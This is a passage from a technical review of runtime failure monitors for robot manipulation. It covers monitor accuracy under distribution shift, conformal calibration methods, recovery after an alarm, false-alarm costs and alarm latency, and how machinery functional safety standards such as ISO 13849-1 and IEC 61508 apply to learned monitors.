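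Accuracy can fall in a new environment even when accuracy on the line holds. With $a=-0.6$ and $b=1$, for example, a model with 95% accuracy in the original environment would have 85% in the new one, and a model with 99% would have 96%. The pattern would justify choosing the monitor that performed best in the original environment, but a certifier also needs that monitor's error rate in the new one. That rate depends on $a$ and $b$, which have to be measured for the shift in question.

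Miller and colleagues also found an exception. Among models that recognised tumours in tissue images with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Using the same data, Teney and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten networks for different lengths of time and with different random seeds, and added versions trained to rely on different features. They found that, past a certain point, models that did better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. Four of five further datasets also showed inverse patterns to some extent. A developer who picks the version of a monitor with the best laboratory result may therefore reject the one that would have worked best for the customer.

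Pooling the test data can hide this problem. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, compared 1,800 classifiers of chest X-rays on 71,433 images from a new source. The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and on new data was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images. They had searched for a subset with a negative correlation, so finding one would prove little by itself. But they tested it on models not used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. Such subsets varied greatly in size, and in a test with drawings the subset was only 6% of the data. The preprint describes the overall pattern as "often" an artefact of pooling, while the published abstract uses the more cautious "can be". A certifier therefore needs results by lighting, object and kind of failure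 as well as the average.

Noisy labels may make progress monitors especially prone to losing accuracy in a new environment. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the relationship between accuracy in the original environment and accuracy in a new one can become nearly inverse when models memorise wrong labels and the data contain many irrelevant features, and that more training data can make this worse. Progress labels based on elapsed time are noisy, and kitchen images contain a lot of irrelevant detail. But the paper's experiments used two image datasets, and nobody has shown the effect in a progress monitor.

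There is little evidence from robots. Podolinsky and colleagues compared three detectors, and the one that scored best on familiar skills scored worst on unseen ones. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) studied policies rather than monitors, and tested whether results on recorded validation episodes predict success on the robot. Only five of 67 metrics did so reliably, and only for 21 versions of one type of policy on an insertion task. All five were similar measures of how smooth the predicted movements were. None predicted how often the robot picked up the object, plausibly because grasps fail at first contact and replayed recordings do not reproduce contact. A monitor tested only on recordings could have the same weakness.

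### Unfamiliar input and failure

Agia's tests with the altered box showed that novelty detectors can interrupt a policy that is succeeding. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use a simple simulation to compare novelty with safety directly. A small neural network balances a pole on a moving cart. A run is safe if, for 20 steps, the pole's angle $\theta_t$ stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart's position $x_t$ stays within 2.4 units of the centre. The safety margin is the smallest distance to either limit during the run:

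$$\rho = \min_t \min\big(12-|\theta_t|,\; 2.4-|x_t|\big).$$

If the pole tilts by at most 5 degrees and the cart moves at most 1 unit from the centre, the margin is $\min(7, 1.4) = 1.4$. A negative margin means the run was unsafe.

Lin and colleagues varied gravity, pole length and pole mass, and averaged the results of 100 simulations for each setting. They calculated how likely each run would have been under the training conditions. In many settings this likelihood dropped sharply while the safety margin stayed high, so a novelty alarm would have stopped many safe runs. For example, the controller coped well with different pole masses, although it did worse as gravity increased.

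Ward and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own monitor. In a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, they changed the block's colour to force failures, and the monitor's score rose. However, a policy that coped with the new colour would have triggered the same alarm. They acknowledge that a harmless change of background could cause false alarms. The dropped cable is the opposite case, a failure that ended in a familiar-looking scene.

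Lin and colleagues instead predict the safety margin itself and raise an alarm when it is likely to become negative. This is the right quantity to predict, but their method assumes error-free knowledge of the system's state, the map and the obstacles, which a kitchen robot doesn't have if it can't tell whether it is holding the bowl.

Novelty is still useful as a sign that the calibration data no longer match the conditions. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this idea on models that screen text for harmful content, comparing the distribution of recent scores with a stored reference. The check detected 86.8% of artificial shifts. When it compared 100 scores at a time, detection took about 40 inputs on average, so a robot monitor that produced one score per rollout would detect a shift only after about 40 rollouts. Without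 recalibration, the false-alarm rate rose 5.4-fold on varied real traffic. The test also measured changes in the scores rather than losses of accuracy.

### Reweighting the calibration rollouts

If the new environment has familiar conditions in different proportions, the old calibration data may still be enough. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration rollouts whose conditions are more common in the new place. For a rollout in conditions $X_i$, the weight is the likelihood ratio $w_i = p_{\text{new}}(X_i)/p_{\text{old}}(X_i)$. With $M_i$ as the maximum alarm score of successful rollout $i$, the threshold is the weighted quantile that Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, give in a general form:

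$$\hat\delta = \inf\left\{\delta : \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[M_i > \delta]}{\sum_j w_j} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

The exact guarantee also requires including the new rollout, with its own weight and an infinite score. This corresponds to the "+1" in the ordinary rule.

Suppose 40 of 50 successful calibration rollouts took place by day and 10 in the evening, while 80% of successes in the new kitchen will take place in the evening. The weights are $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ for a daytime rollout and $0.8/0.2 = 4$ for an evening one. The effective sample size,

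$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{50^2}{162.5} \approx 15,$$

shows how much information remains. A new evening rollout makes up $4/54$, or 7.4%, of the total weight. This is already more than a 5% target permits, so no finite threshold exists for it, although 50 unweighted rollouts would have been plenty.

The method assumes that every condition in the new kitchen also occurred in the old one, that scores and outcomes depend on the conditions in the same way in both kitchens, and that the weights are correct. Lou and Luo prove that when a developer has to estimate the weights, the error rate exceeds its target by at most the sum of three terms, except with a small allowed probability. The first term is the error in the weights multiplied by how strongly the risk depends on the conditions, the second comes from the limited sample, and the third is the change in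 how outcomes depend on the conditions. As with $\lambda$ in the earlier bound, nobody can estimate that change without outcomes from the new environment.

Estimating weights from images is difficult because images have so many dimensions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, do it for recorded trajectories with nearest neighbours:

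$$\hat w(X) = \left(\frac{r_{\text{old}}(X)}{r_{\text{new}}(X)}\right)^{p},$$

where $r$ is the distance from a trajectory to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the old or new data, and $p$ is the number of dimensions of the numerical summary that represents it. With 32 dimensions, a distance ratio of 2 gives a weight of over four billion. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the weights to a fixed range. They also assume that the rule linking trajectories to labels stays the same, which is reasonable in their case because a formula computes each label from the trajectory. In the kitchen, the label depends on where the bowl ended up, which the recording may not show.

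Limiting the weights can hide a failure of reweighting. Leong estimated weights by training a simple model to distinguish old inputs from new ones. For three of four text classifiers, the model separated them perfectly and every weight fell to the lower limit. Equal weights have the same effect as no reweighting, but they give an effective sample size equal to the full sample, so that diagnostic would show no problem. Reducing the data to 32 dimensions raised coverage (the rate at which the prediction sets contain the right answer) by 33 and 20.5 percentage points for two classifiers on one type of shift. Leong did not repeat the measurement on the others.

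### A margin for the worst case

A developer who cannot estimate weights can assume a limit on the shift and calibrate for the worst case within it. Robust conformal prediction works this way, and Lin and colleagues point out that its guarantee holds only if the shift stays within the assumed limit.

A simple version uses the total variation distance between the distributions of maximum scores from successful rollouts in the two kitchens. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the false-alarm rate at any fixed threshold can rise by at most $\varepsilon$. To keep the rate below 5% when $\varepsilon = 2\%$, the developer calibrates for 3%, which takes at least 33 successful rollouts instead of 19. If $\varepsilon$ is 5% or more, the method gives no finite threshold.

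The limit can be hard to justify. In the evening-light example, the distance is two-thirds, far too large for this method, although a single new threshold would have solved the problem. Measuring the distance in a new kitchen requires successful rollouts from that kitchen, and a developer who has them can recalibrate instead. The method makes more sense for a group of similar sites, where measurements at some sites support an assumption about the next. The margin raises the threshold, so the monitor misses more failures. Protecting the detection rate in the same way would require lowering the threshold, and the two requirements may be incompatible.

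### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

Adaptive conformal prediction, a method by Gibbs and Candès that Lin and colleagues use, needs no assumption about the new environment. It changes the target level after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t).$$

Applied to false alarms, $e_t$ is 1 if successful rollout $t$ had an alarm and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. A false alarm lowers the level and so raises the threshold, while each success without an alarm lowers the threshold slightly. However conditions change, after $T$ successes

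$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With a 5% target, a starting level of 5% and $\gamma=0.05$, the right-hand side is $20/T$. After 100 successes, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 25%. It takes 2,000 successes to guarantee that the rate is within one percentage point of the target.

The long-run average can also hide periods in which the monitor is useless. In the same example, a single false alarm reduces the level from 5% to 0.25%. If the calibration set stays at 50 rollouts, the threshold becomes infinite for the next seven successes, and the monitor misses every failure until then. A smaller $\gamma$ avoids such jumps but makes the guarantee slower to take effect.

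The feedback is also hard to get. Lin and colleagues predict the movements of cars, so they learn the true outcome shortly afterwards. A task monitor's alarm, however, interrupts the rollout, so nobody can observe whether it would have succeeded. The developer would have to let some rollouts continue after an alarm, which may be acceptable when a bowl task stalls but not where people depend on the alarm. Feedback about failures the monitor missed has to come from a person or another sensor. Because the threshold keeps changing, the monitor in use also soon differs from the one a laboratory tested.

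### Fresh calibration on site

The most direct fix is to record successful rollouts in the new kitchen and repeat the ordinary calibration on them. This restores the bound on false alarms whatever caused the shift, as long as the kitchen, the policy and the recovery do not change afterward.

Small samples limit what such a calibration can establish. Ward and colleagues set thresholds on seven successful rollouts and evaluated them on another seven, aiming for 15% false alarms. With so few rollouts, the exact rule uses the highest of the seven calibration maxima. Chance alone would make the measured share of successes without an alarm vary with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Ward and colleagues found that this share did not always match the target, but they had too few rollouts to tell whether the mismatch came from a real shift or from chance.

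A successful recalibration can also hide a useless monitor. The model described earlier had learned to treat an open drawer as a sign of failure. In a kitchen with open drawers, all successful rollouts get high alarm scores, so calibration raises the threshold above them. The false-alarm rate returns to its target, but the monitor now misses most stalls. Only failures recorded on site would reveal this. Retraining with those recordings can also replace the misleading cue, which a new threshold cannot do.

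| Cause of the loss | Weighted calibration | Worst-case threshold | Online adjustment | Fresh calibration on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misleading cue** | No, if the cue's link to the outcome changed | False alarms only, within the limit | False alarms only | False alarms only; detection needs retraining |
| **Failure not in the image** | No | No | No | No |
| **Changed mix of failures** | Corrects the stated detection rate if the new mix is known | Gives a lower limit on detection if the change in mix is bounded | Only with feedback on missed failures | Measures the new detection rate if the data include enough failures |
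| **Unrecorded states** | No, there is nothing to reweight | Only within the limit | False alarms, after a delay | False alarms, if the recovery was active during recording |
| **Wrong threshold, intact ranking** | Yes, if the old data cover the new conditions | False alarms, but with more missed failures | Yes, after a delay | Yes |

Adding a wrist camera or a gripper sensor to reveal failed grasps changes the monitor's input, so the developer has to retrain and recalibrate the model. The error rates measured with the old camera no longer apply.

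## Recovery, stopping and reaction time after an alarm

An alarm helps only if it starts a response that suits the scene and comes early enough. The easiest response is to try again, but a retry often fails for the same reason as the first attempt. Responses that repair the scene can recover from more failures, but they can also ruin an attempt that was going well.

### What each response assumes about the scene

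| Response | In the kitchen | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| **Retry** | The arm returns to its starting posture and reaches for the bowl again. | The policy can handle the scene, and the first attempt failed by bad luck. |
| **Restore the scene** | The arm closes the drawer and then tries again. | The change is reversible, and the next skill does not need it. |
| **Switch skill** | Another policy or another grasp takes over. | The robot has a skill that fits and can tell which one it is. |
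| **Ask a person** | The arm waits for help. | Somebody is available, and the scene can wait. |
| **Stop** | The arm stands still. | Standing still is harmless, whatever the arm is holding or pressing against. |

Restoring the scene can be wrong even when the robot does it perfectly. If the next skill is to put a spoon in the drawer, the open drawer is a precondition, so the robot should not close it. Wagh and colleagues therefore limit restoration to side effects of earlier skills.

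*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these responses. A vision-language model compares recent images with the initial scene. If the scene is intact but the policy has stalled, a person demonstrates the task. If the scene is disturbed, a separate recovery policy follows an instruction such as "push the stuck ring down", or a person takes over if the policy's training did not cover that instruction. The vision-language model then checks that the scene is workable before the task policy starts again. After two interventions in a row, a person carries out the whole next attempt, which prevents an endless cycle of failed recoveries. On four real tasks, adding the recovery skills raised mean success from 77.5% to 87.5%.

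Recovery and stopping start only after an alarm. The monitor in *RESETTLE* (2026) triggers when the policy's proposed movements are inconsistent with one another, and the paper describes seven failed rollouts in which it never triggered. In one, the robot knocked the bowl away while placing something in it. In another, the bowl got caught against a drawer. The proposed movements stayed consistent throughout. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such failures are.

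### Trying again from a disturbed scene

In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how well policies continue after something has gone wrong. They took moments from simulated rollouts when the robot had, for example, lost its grip or displaced an object. They recreated each moment by replaying the recorded actions, then let a policy carry on. The test covered six policies and 200 disturbed scenes in each of two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboTwin.

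On LIBERO, the UnifoLM policy succeeded in 98.8% of attempts from a normal start but only 48.0% from a disturbed scene (95% interval 41.6% to 54.6%). The policy that recovered best, $\pi_{0.5}$, fell from 94.2% to 64.4%. These percentages don't estimate how often a robot would recover in use, because Li, Zhao and colleagues kept only scenes from which four reference policies had recovered in 10% to 90% of trials. But they show that success from a normal start does not reliably predict recovery, since UnifoLM scored highest of the six policies from a normal start and ranked fourth from disturbed scenes.

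Policies were especially bad at recovering from scenes left by their own failures. On RoboTwin, four policies recovered in only 15% to 20% of such trials, while the best other policy for each group of scenes recovered in 58% to 70%. Selection explains part of this gap, since each policy was tested on scenes from attempts it had already failed, and the best alternative was identified only after the test. Still, switching to a different policy looks more promising than retrying with the same one.

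Retrying helps when failures are random, but not when the scene causes them. Wagh and colleagues found that, from a normal start, a single attempt succeeded 35% of the time and every set of eight attempts included at least one success. This is close to the rate expected if attempts were independent, $1-0.65^8 \approx 97\%$. From the scene that earlier skills had left behind, all eight attempts failed.

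Some policies also keep a memory of recent images and movements, so a failed attempt continues to influence the next one. After an alarm, FARE, the recovery system of Li and colleagues, leaves the scene as it is and compares three options for the memory: keeping it, deleting its recent part, or clearing it completely. On a real two-armed robot, success rose from 43 to 50 out of 60 trials, a difference that chance could explain.

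Human takeover does not always succeed either. In a small test with 50 of the LIBERO scenes, a person completed the task in 82% of scenes when taking control at the moment of the disturbance, and in 88% when a learned monitor decided the moment of the handover.

### Putting the scene back

In Wagh and colleagues' simulated kitchen, an alarm starts a learned policy that moves the drawer until it is close to its usual position or 150 steps have passed. The arm then returns to its starting posture and the interrupted skill resumes. The system handles up to two alarms per skill. Wagh and colleagues also fine-tuned the skills on 581 demonstrations that began from imperfectly restored scenes.

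The table gives the results for the ten difficult chains, with 1,000 attempts per row.

| Response | First two skills succeed | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 34.3% | 7.6% |
| **Retry from the starting posture** | 43.2% | 12.9% |
| **Fine-tuned skills, no recovery** | 40.4% | 11.4% |
| **Learned restoration** | 45.9% | 17.5% |
| **Learned restoration and fine-tuned skills** | 49.6% | 26.5% |
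| **Perfect reset by the simulator** | 67.3% | 51.8% |

The retry had the same time budget as the restoration, so extra time alone does not explain the rise to 26.5%. However, the evidence is not strong, because the comparison with no recovery gave p = 0.047 over ten chains, without a correction for testing several conditions. Easier chains would probably gain less.

Even with a perfect reset, the robot failed to finish almost half of the attempts. This is about what one would expect, since the skills' average success rate was 79% and $0.79^3$ is 49%.

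Whether restoration helped depended on the chain. In two chains, an open drawer blocked a skill that did not use it, and restoration completed 27% and 29% of attempts, compared with 0% and 12% for a retry. In two others, restoration lowered success from 32% to 21% and from 25% to 10% compared with no recovery. Wagh and colleagues explain that the interrupted skill in these chains operated the drawer, so the recovery undid what the skill had done. This explanation does not fit every case, since a third chain of this type did slightly better with restoration (35%) than with a retry (30%). In three more chains, a displaced object was in the way, and neither restoration nor a retry ever succeeded. The single-chain results for restoration average 15.6%, but the table gives 17.5%, so the two seem to come from different runs, and differences of a few points mean little.

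Recovery also had mixed effects in *RESCUE*, which tested a fixed script in simulation: the robot freezes, lowers and opens its gripper if it is closed, then retracts. With one policy, the script increased the number of failures that still had a recoverable moment from 14 to 33 out of 66. With another, the number stayed at 25 out of 55. With a version of the first policy whose movements were deliberately disturbed, the number fell from 51 to 41 out of 87.

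On the real arm, Wagh and colleagues used a different recovery, prompting the vision-language-action model to repair a failed placement. With this recovery, 3 of 21 flagged attempts succeeded, compared with 0 of 19 without it. If the recovery had no effect, all three successes would still fall in the recovery group by chance about 13% of the time. Overall success did not change measurably, and they claim only that the loop is feasible.

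### A loop that worked on familiar tasks

The trials of *RoboMonitor* went much better. Its predictions triggered predefined recoveries in a simulated toolbox task and on a real two-armed robot packing reels into a tote.

| | Reel packing, real | Toolbox sorting, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| **Trials** | 40 | 40 |
| **Failures detected** | 15 of 18 | 11 of 12 |
| **Recoveries that worked** | 13 of 15 | 11 of 11 |
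| **False recovery triggers** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tasks completed** | 35 | 39 |

The real system detected and repaired 13 of 18 failures (72%). It missed three failures and failed to recover from two others, which would account for the five incomplete trials if each occurred in a separate trial. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the missed-detection rate is wide, from 4% to 41%. Zero false triggers in 40 trials is compatible with a false-trigger rate of up to about 7% per trial.

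The monitor had been trained on labelled data from both tasks, so the trials are evidence that a loop can work where its designers know the task and the likely failures. They don't show how it would perform in a new workcell.

### What false alarms cost

Take the 50% detection rate and 26% false-alarm rate from the real arm of Wagh and colleagues, and suppose the policy fails in 10% of attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor then raises 50 true alarms, from 100 failures, and 234 false ones, from 900 successes. The share of alarms that are real is

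$$\frac{50}{50+234} \approx 17.6\%,$$

or fewer than one in five. If each alarm called a person, that person would come 284 times to deal with 50 failures, while another 50 went unnoticed. Half of the alarms would be real only if the policy failed in 34% of attempts.

An automatic recovery responds to every alarm, however many are false, but it can ruin an attempt that would have succeeded. Let $r$ be the chance that it rescues a failing attempt and $h$ the chance that it ruins a successful one. With the numbers above, recovery increases the number of completed tasks only if $50r > 234h$. At the real arm's rescue rate of 3 in 21, $h$ would have to be below about 3%.

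*RESCUE* contains a similar calculation for stopping and starting afresh. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, but a false alarm costs a reset and a new attempt. With a share $p$ of attempts failing, the break-even false-alarm rate is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\text{average saving per failure}}{\text{extra cost per false alarm}}.$$

The calculation counts a reset as 1 and a typical successful attempt as 0.1. One monitor measured how long the gripper had barely moved. It raised an alarm in 88% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220, by which time a typical successful attempt would have finished. This saved 0.079 resets per failure, while each false alarm wasted the equivalent of 1.24 resets. At a failure rate of 13.7%, the break-even false-alarm rate $f^*$ is 1.0%. The monitor's rate was 7.25%, so ignoring its alarms would have wasted less than acting on them.

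Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would do no better than never intervening if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successes, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms came. Alarms wasted less time when they started the scripted recovery instead of a reset, but this still did not establish an advantage over never intervening. These results apply to failures that do no harm before the time limit, which was true of every failure in the simulation. If a failure can break something or injure someone, stopping it can prevent that harm as well as save time.

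### How far an arm moves before the alarm

The slope rule that Wagh and colleagues used in simulation needs eight samples, taken 0.15 seconds apart, and three flat results in a row. Suppose that progress stops and that the slope looks flat only once all eight samples come from after that moment. For an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second, the delay adds up as follows:

| Part of the delay | Time | Distance |
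|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next sample | 0 to 0.15 s | 0 to 4 cm |
| Filling the window (seven intervals) | 1.05 s | 26 cm |
| Two more flat results | 0.30 s | 8 cm |
| Computing the score | 0.006 s | under 1 cm |
| **Total before the alarm** | **roughly 1.4 s** | **about 35 cm** |

The arm's braking time adds to this delay. A hovering arm covers no distance while the monitor waits, but an arm that has dropped the bowl and continues its placing motion does. Thirty-five centimetres is enough to reach a hand on the other side of the plate. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second would cover about two metres in the same time.

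A shorter window would trigger the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms. With four samples instead of eight, the alarm would come 0.6 seconds and 15 cm earlier. But the slope would be about 2.9 times as noisy if the noise in the scores is independent, because the error of a slope fitted to $n$ samples is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(n^2-1)}$.

Larger models add computing time. *RoboMonitor* takes 180 to 200 milliseconds per prediction, and the arm moves about 5 cm in that time. In FARE, computing one batch of movements takes more than six seconds, so two unproductive batches in a row mean at least 12 seconds of computation if the robot waits for each. The deadline rule that Wagh and colleagues use on a real arm can also delay an alarm, because it cannot raise one before the deadline even if the bowl slips early in the skill.

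A progress alarm can therefore protect people from hazards that take many seconds to develop and that a stop or a call for help can end, such as a gas leak that a stalled robot has not yet shut off. It cannot prevent a collision or a trapped finger, because the contact happens before the alarm. At most, it can limit how long the arm presses, if the robot responds by releasing the hand. Stopping can also be unsafe, since a walking robot may fall when its power is cut.

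### Why the monitor and the recovery need a joint test

Testing the parts separately does not predict how the loop will perform. In the simulated chains, restoration alone added 9.9 percentage points and fine-tuning alone added 3.8, but together they added 18.9. A recovery policy that put displaced objects back succeeded 65% of the time when tested alone, but full-chain success with it was about 10%. When Wagh and colleagues replaced an earlier monitor with one that ranked failures much better, the loop completed about as many chains as before. Success was 22.6% when they gave the system the true moment of each handover between skills, compared with 26.5% with the learned monitor. They conclude that restoration quality limits the result.

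The recovery also changes the monitor's input. A robot that closes a drawer or puts a bowl back intentionally undoes steps of the task, so a falling progress score may mean that the recovery is working, even if it sets off another alarm. Wagh and colleagues suspect that choosing when to hand control back is now the main difficulty. Switching the monitor off during recovery would avoid repeated alarms, but with two recoveries of up to 150 steps each, the robot could run unmonitored for 15 seconds per skill.

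A mistaken recovery can create a hazard that the original failure did not. The script in *RESCUE* lowers the arm and opens the gripper, which is harmless if the robot is holding a wooden block but not if it is holding a kettle of boiling water. A restoring policy that closes the drawer stops only when the drawer is nearly shut or time runs out, even if someone's fingers are in the gap. A false alarm could start either movement during a task that was going well. The monitor's error rates do not measure this risk, which changes with the recovery script even if the monitor stays the same.

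An alternative is to design the fallback before an alarm occurs. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) does this for robots whose perception may fail. Its controller repeatedly plans ahead and always keeps open a path to a "safe recovery set", a group of states in which the robot can remain safely without knowing its exact state. In simulation, the monitor still sometimes triggered the fallback unnecessarily, and the method does not allow a return to normal operation afterwards. To use this idea in the kitchen, a designer would have to find positions in which an arm holding a full bowl can wait safely even when its cameras are wrong.

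## What machinery law and functional safety standards require

Machinery law requires a manufacturer to identify the ways a machine could injure someone. For each hazard, the manufacturer must choose a protective measure, determine how reliable it has to be, and provide evidence that it is that reliable. The law doesn't set an accuracy target for a monitor.

### From a hazard to a required level

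The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to determine the limits of the machine, including foreseeable misuse, then identify the hazards and estimate how severe and how probable each injury is. If a risk needs reducing, the manufacturer must first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about any remaining risks.

The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. An arm sold for private homes might count as such an appliance, so suppose the arm works in a canteen. Suppose also that it turns off the gas burner after cooking.

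| Hazard | Usual protection | What the progress alarm adds |
|---|---|---|
| **The arm hits someone's head** | Limits on speed and force, or a sensor that detects people | Nothing; the task may be going well |
| **The arm traps a hand against the drawer** | A force limit | Nothing reliable; the alarm comes after the contact |
| **The arm drops a pan of hot water** | A gripper that holds when power fails | Nothing; the water has already spilled |
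| **The arm stalls before turning off the burner** | An automatic gas shut-off | Possibly the signal that closes the gas supply |

The monitor has a protective function only for the burner, and the designer has a simpler option there. A timer could close the gas supply unless a switch on the burner knob shows that the burner is off. The timer and switch have known failure rates and don't depend on the lighting.

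If the designer relies on the monitor anyway, the required performance level is determined using ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related control systems in machinery. The designer judges whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed rarely or often, and whether those people could avoid the harm. A burner left on can cause serious burns, and canteen staff are nearby all day, but they could probably notice the flame and turn it off, so the required level is d. It would be e if staff could hardly avoid the harm, and c if they could avoid it but were rarely in the kitchen.

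The resulting requirement is testable. If the burner is still on ten seconds after the arm should have turned it off, the system must close the gas supply, and this shutoff function must meet performance level d. The requirement covers the whole chain from the camera to the valve, so the model alone cannot satisfy it.

### What a performance level measures

A performance level (PL) grades the reliability of a safety function from a to e. Its main measure is PFH_D, the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, one that leaves the function unable to act when needed. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in all industries, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. IEC 62061 applies the same approach to machinery but only goes up to SIL 3.

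| PL | PFH_D per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | $10^{-5}$ to below $10^{-4}$ | none |
| **b** | $3\times10^{-6}$ to below $10^{-5}$ | 1 |
| **c** | $10^{-6}$ to below $3\times10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| **d** | $10^{-7}$ to below $10^{-6}$ | 2 |
| **e** | below $10^{-7}$ | 3 |

At the upper limit of PL d, a machine would have one dangerous failure in a million hours on average, or about 114 years of continuous operation. A low PFH_D is not enough by itself. The design also has to meet conditions on its structure, which the standard sorts into five categories:

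| Category | Structure | Effect of a single fault |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | One channel, suitable components | The function can fail |
| **1** | One channel, well-tried components | The function can fail, but this is less likely |
| **2** | One channel with automatic tests at intervals | The function can fail until the next test finds the fault |
| **3** | Usually two channels | The function still works, though some faults stay hidden |
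| **4** | Usually two channels with thorough fault detection | The function still works, even if hidden faults accumulate |

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own tests detect. With $\lambda_{DD}$ as the rate of detected dangerous failures and $\lambda_D$ as the rate of all dangerous failures,

$$DC = \frac{\sum \lambda_{DD}}{\sum \lambda_D}.$$

ISO 13849-1 calls coverage low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%.

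A short calculation shows why structure matters. For a single channel without tests, PFH_D is one divided by the mean time to a dangerous failure. The standard lets designers claim at most 100 years for such a channel, so the best possible value is

$$\frac{1}{100 \times 8{,}760\ \text{h}} \approx 1.14 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{per hour},$$

which is PL c. Reaching PL d takes automatic tests or a second channel, however good the components are.

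The failure rate of a chain is the sum of the failure rates of its parts. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) gives the figures for an emergency stop that Siemens published as a worked example. Detecting the button press contributes $9.06\times10^{-10}$ per hour, the safety controller $5.00\times10^{-9}$, and the two switches that cut the power $1.45\times10^{-9}$. The total is about $7.4\times10^{-9}$, well within PL e. Under IEC 62061, the same parts come to $1.24\times10^{-8}$, mainly because that standard's model gives the switches a failure rate five times as high. Both totals meet the highest machinery level, but they show that a PFH_D comes from a model of the hardware, not from counting accidents.

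A second channel helps a learned monitor less than it helps a switch. Two computers running the same network would keep working if one computer broke, but both would receive the same image of a hidden bowl and produce the same wrong score. ISO 13849-1 awards points for measures against such common-cause failures, including the use of different technologies in the two channels, and requires at least 65 points. For the burner, a gas sensor would be a far better second channel than a second copy of the model.

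### Random faults, design faults and a network's errors

Functional safety standards divide failures into two kinds. One is random hardware failure, which happens when a part wears out or breaks, as when a relay's contacts weld together. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but large numbers of identical relays fail at a fairly stable rate, so the standards give such failures a probability.

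A systematic failure is caused by an error in specification, design or manufacture, such as a wrong time limit in the code, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. All software failures are systematic, because code does not wear out. The standards require a development process with written requirements, reviews, coding rules, tests and change control to address these failures, and don't assign them a probability. The process becomes stricter at higher levels.

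The PFH_D of the burner function would therefore include failures of the camera, the computer and the valve, but would be calculated as if the software were correct. If the hardware had a PFH_D of $10^{-8}$, the calculated figure would still be $10^{-8}$ even if the monitor missed one stall in five.

A network's error is systematic in the formal sense, since the same images produce the same score. The usual process controls assume that an error is a departure from a specification, which a reviewer can find and correct, but no line of code or single weight contains the mistake "treats an empty gripper as a success". Engineers also often measure how much of the code their tests have executed, but a single image runs nearly every line of a typical network, so full coverage provides almost no evidence that the network will score the next image correctly.

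The error is not a random hardware failure either. Counting missed detections gives an estimate of their rate, but that rate describes the monitor in the test kitchen, with the mix of failures that occurred there. A relay's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, but the manufacturer can specify a temperature range, and an installer can use a thermometer to check that the site is within it. No equivalent instrument can check whether another kitchen is similar enough to the test kitchen.

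In the real-robot trials of *RoboMonitor*, the monitor missed 3 of 18 failures, or 17%. If the arm stalled before turning off the burner once in 1,000 hours, a monitor with that miss rate would leave the burner on about $1.7\times10^{-4}$ times per hour, which is too high for even PL a. At the same stall rate, getting below $10^{-6}$ per hour would require a miss rate below 0.1%. The standards do not provide for converting missed detections into an hourly rate this way, and the result would improve if stalls were rarer, even if the monitor were no better.

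For functions needed less than once a year, IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand. Even the lowest level, SIL 1, requires a probability below 10%. A missed-detection rate of 17% would not meet that requirement, even if one accepted counting missed detections in place of hardware failures.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. The entry does not mention monitors, but a developer would have to explain why the reasons behind it do not apply to a learned monitor. Newer standards for AI in safety functions are meant to provide the missing guidance on learned software.

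### The safety functions that robot standards list

ISO 10218-1 covers industrial robots, and ISO 10218-2 covers the applications and cells that use them. The 2011 editions required PL d and a category 3 structure for most safety-related control functions. The 2025 editions instead list the safety functions and specify a minimum performance for each. Part 2 now also includes the rules for shared workspaces that were previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066.

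The listed functions concern motion and access. They include emergency and protective stops, devices that an operator must hold for the robot to move, and limits on speed, position and force. Ding and colleagues name four established ways for people and robots to share a space: stopping the robot while a person is present, guiding it by hand, keeping a distance that depends on speed, and limiting power and force. None of these functions checks whether the robot is making progress on its task.

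Monitored standstill is the safety function most similar to a progress monitor, but it triggers when an arm that should stay still starts to move, rather than when a task stops advancing. It compares joint positions with a fixed limit, so engineers can specify it exactly and test it without images.

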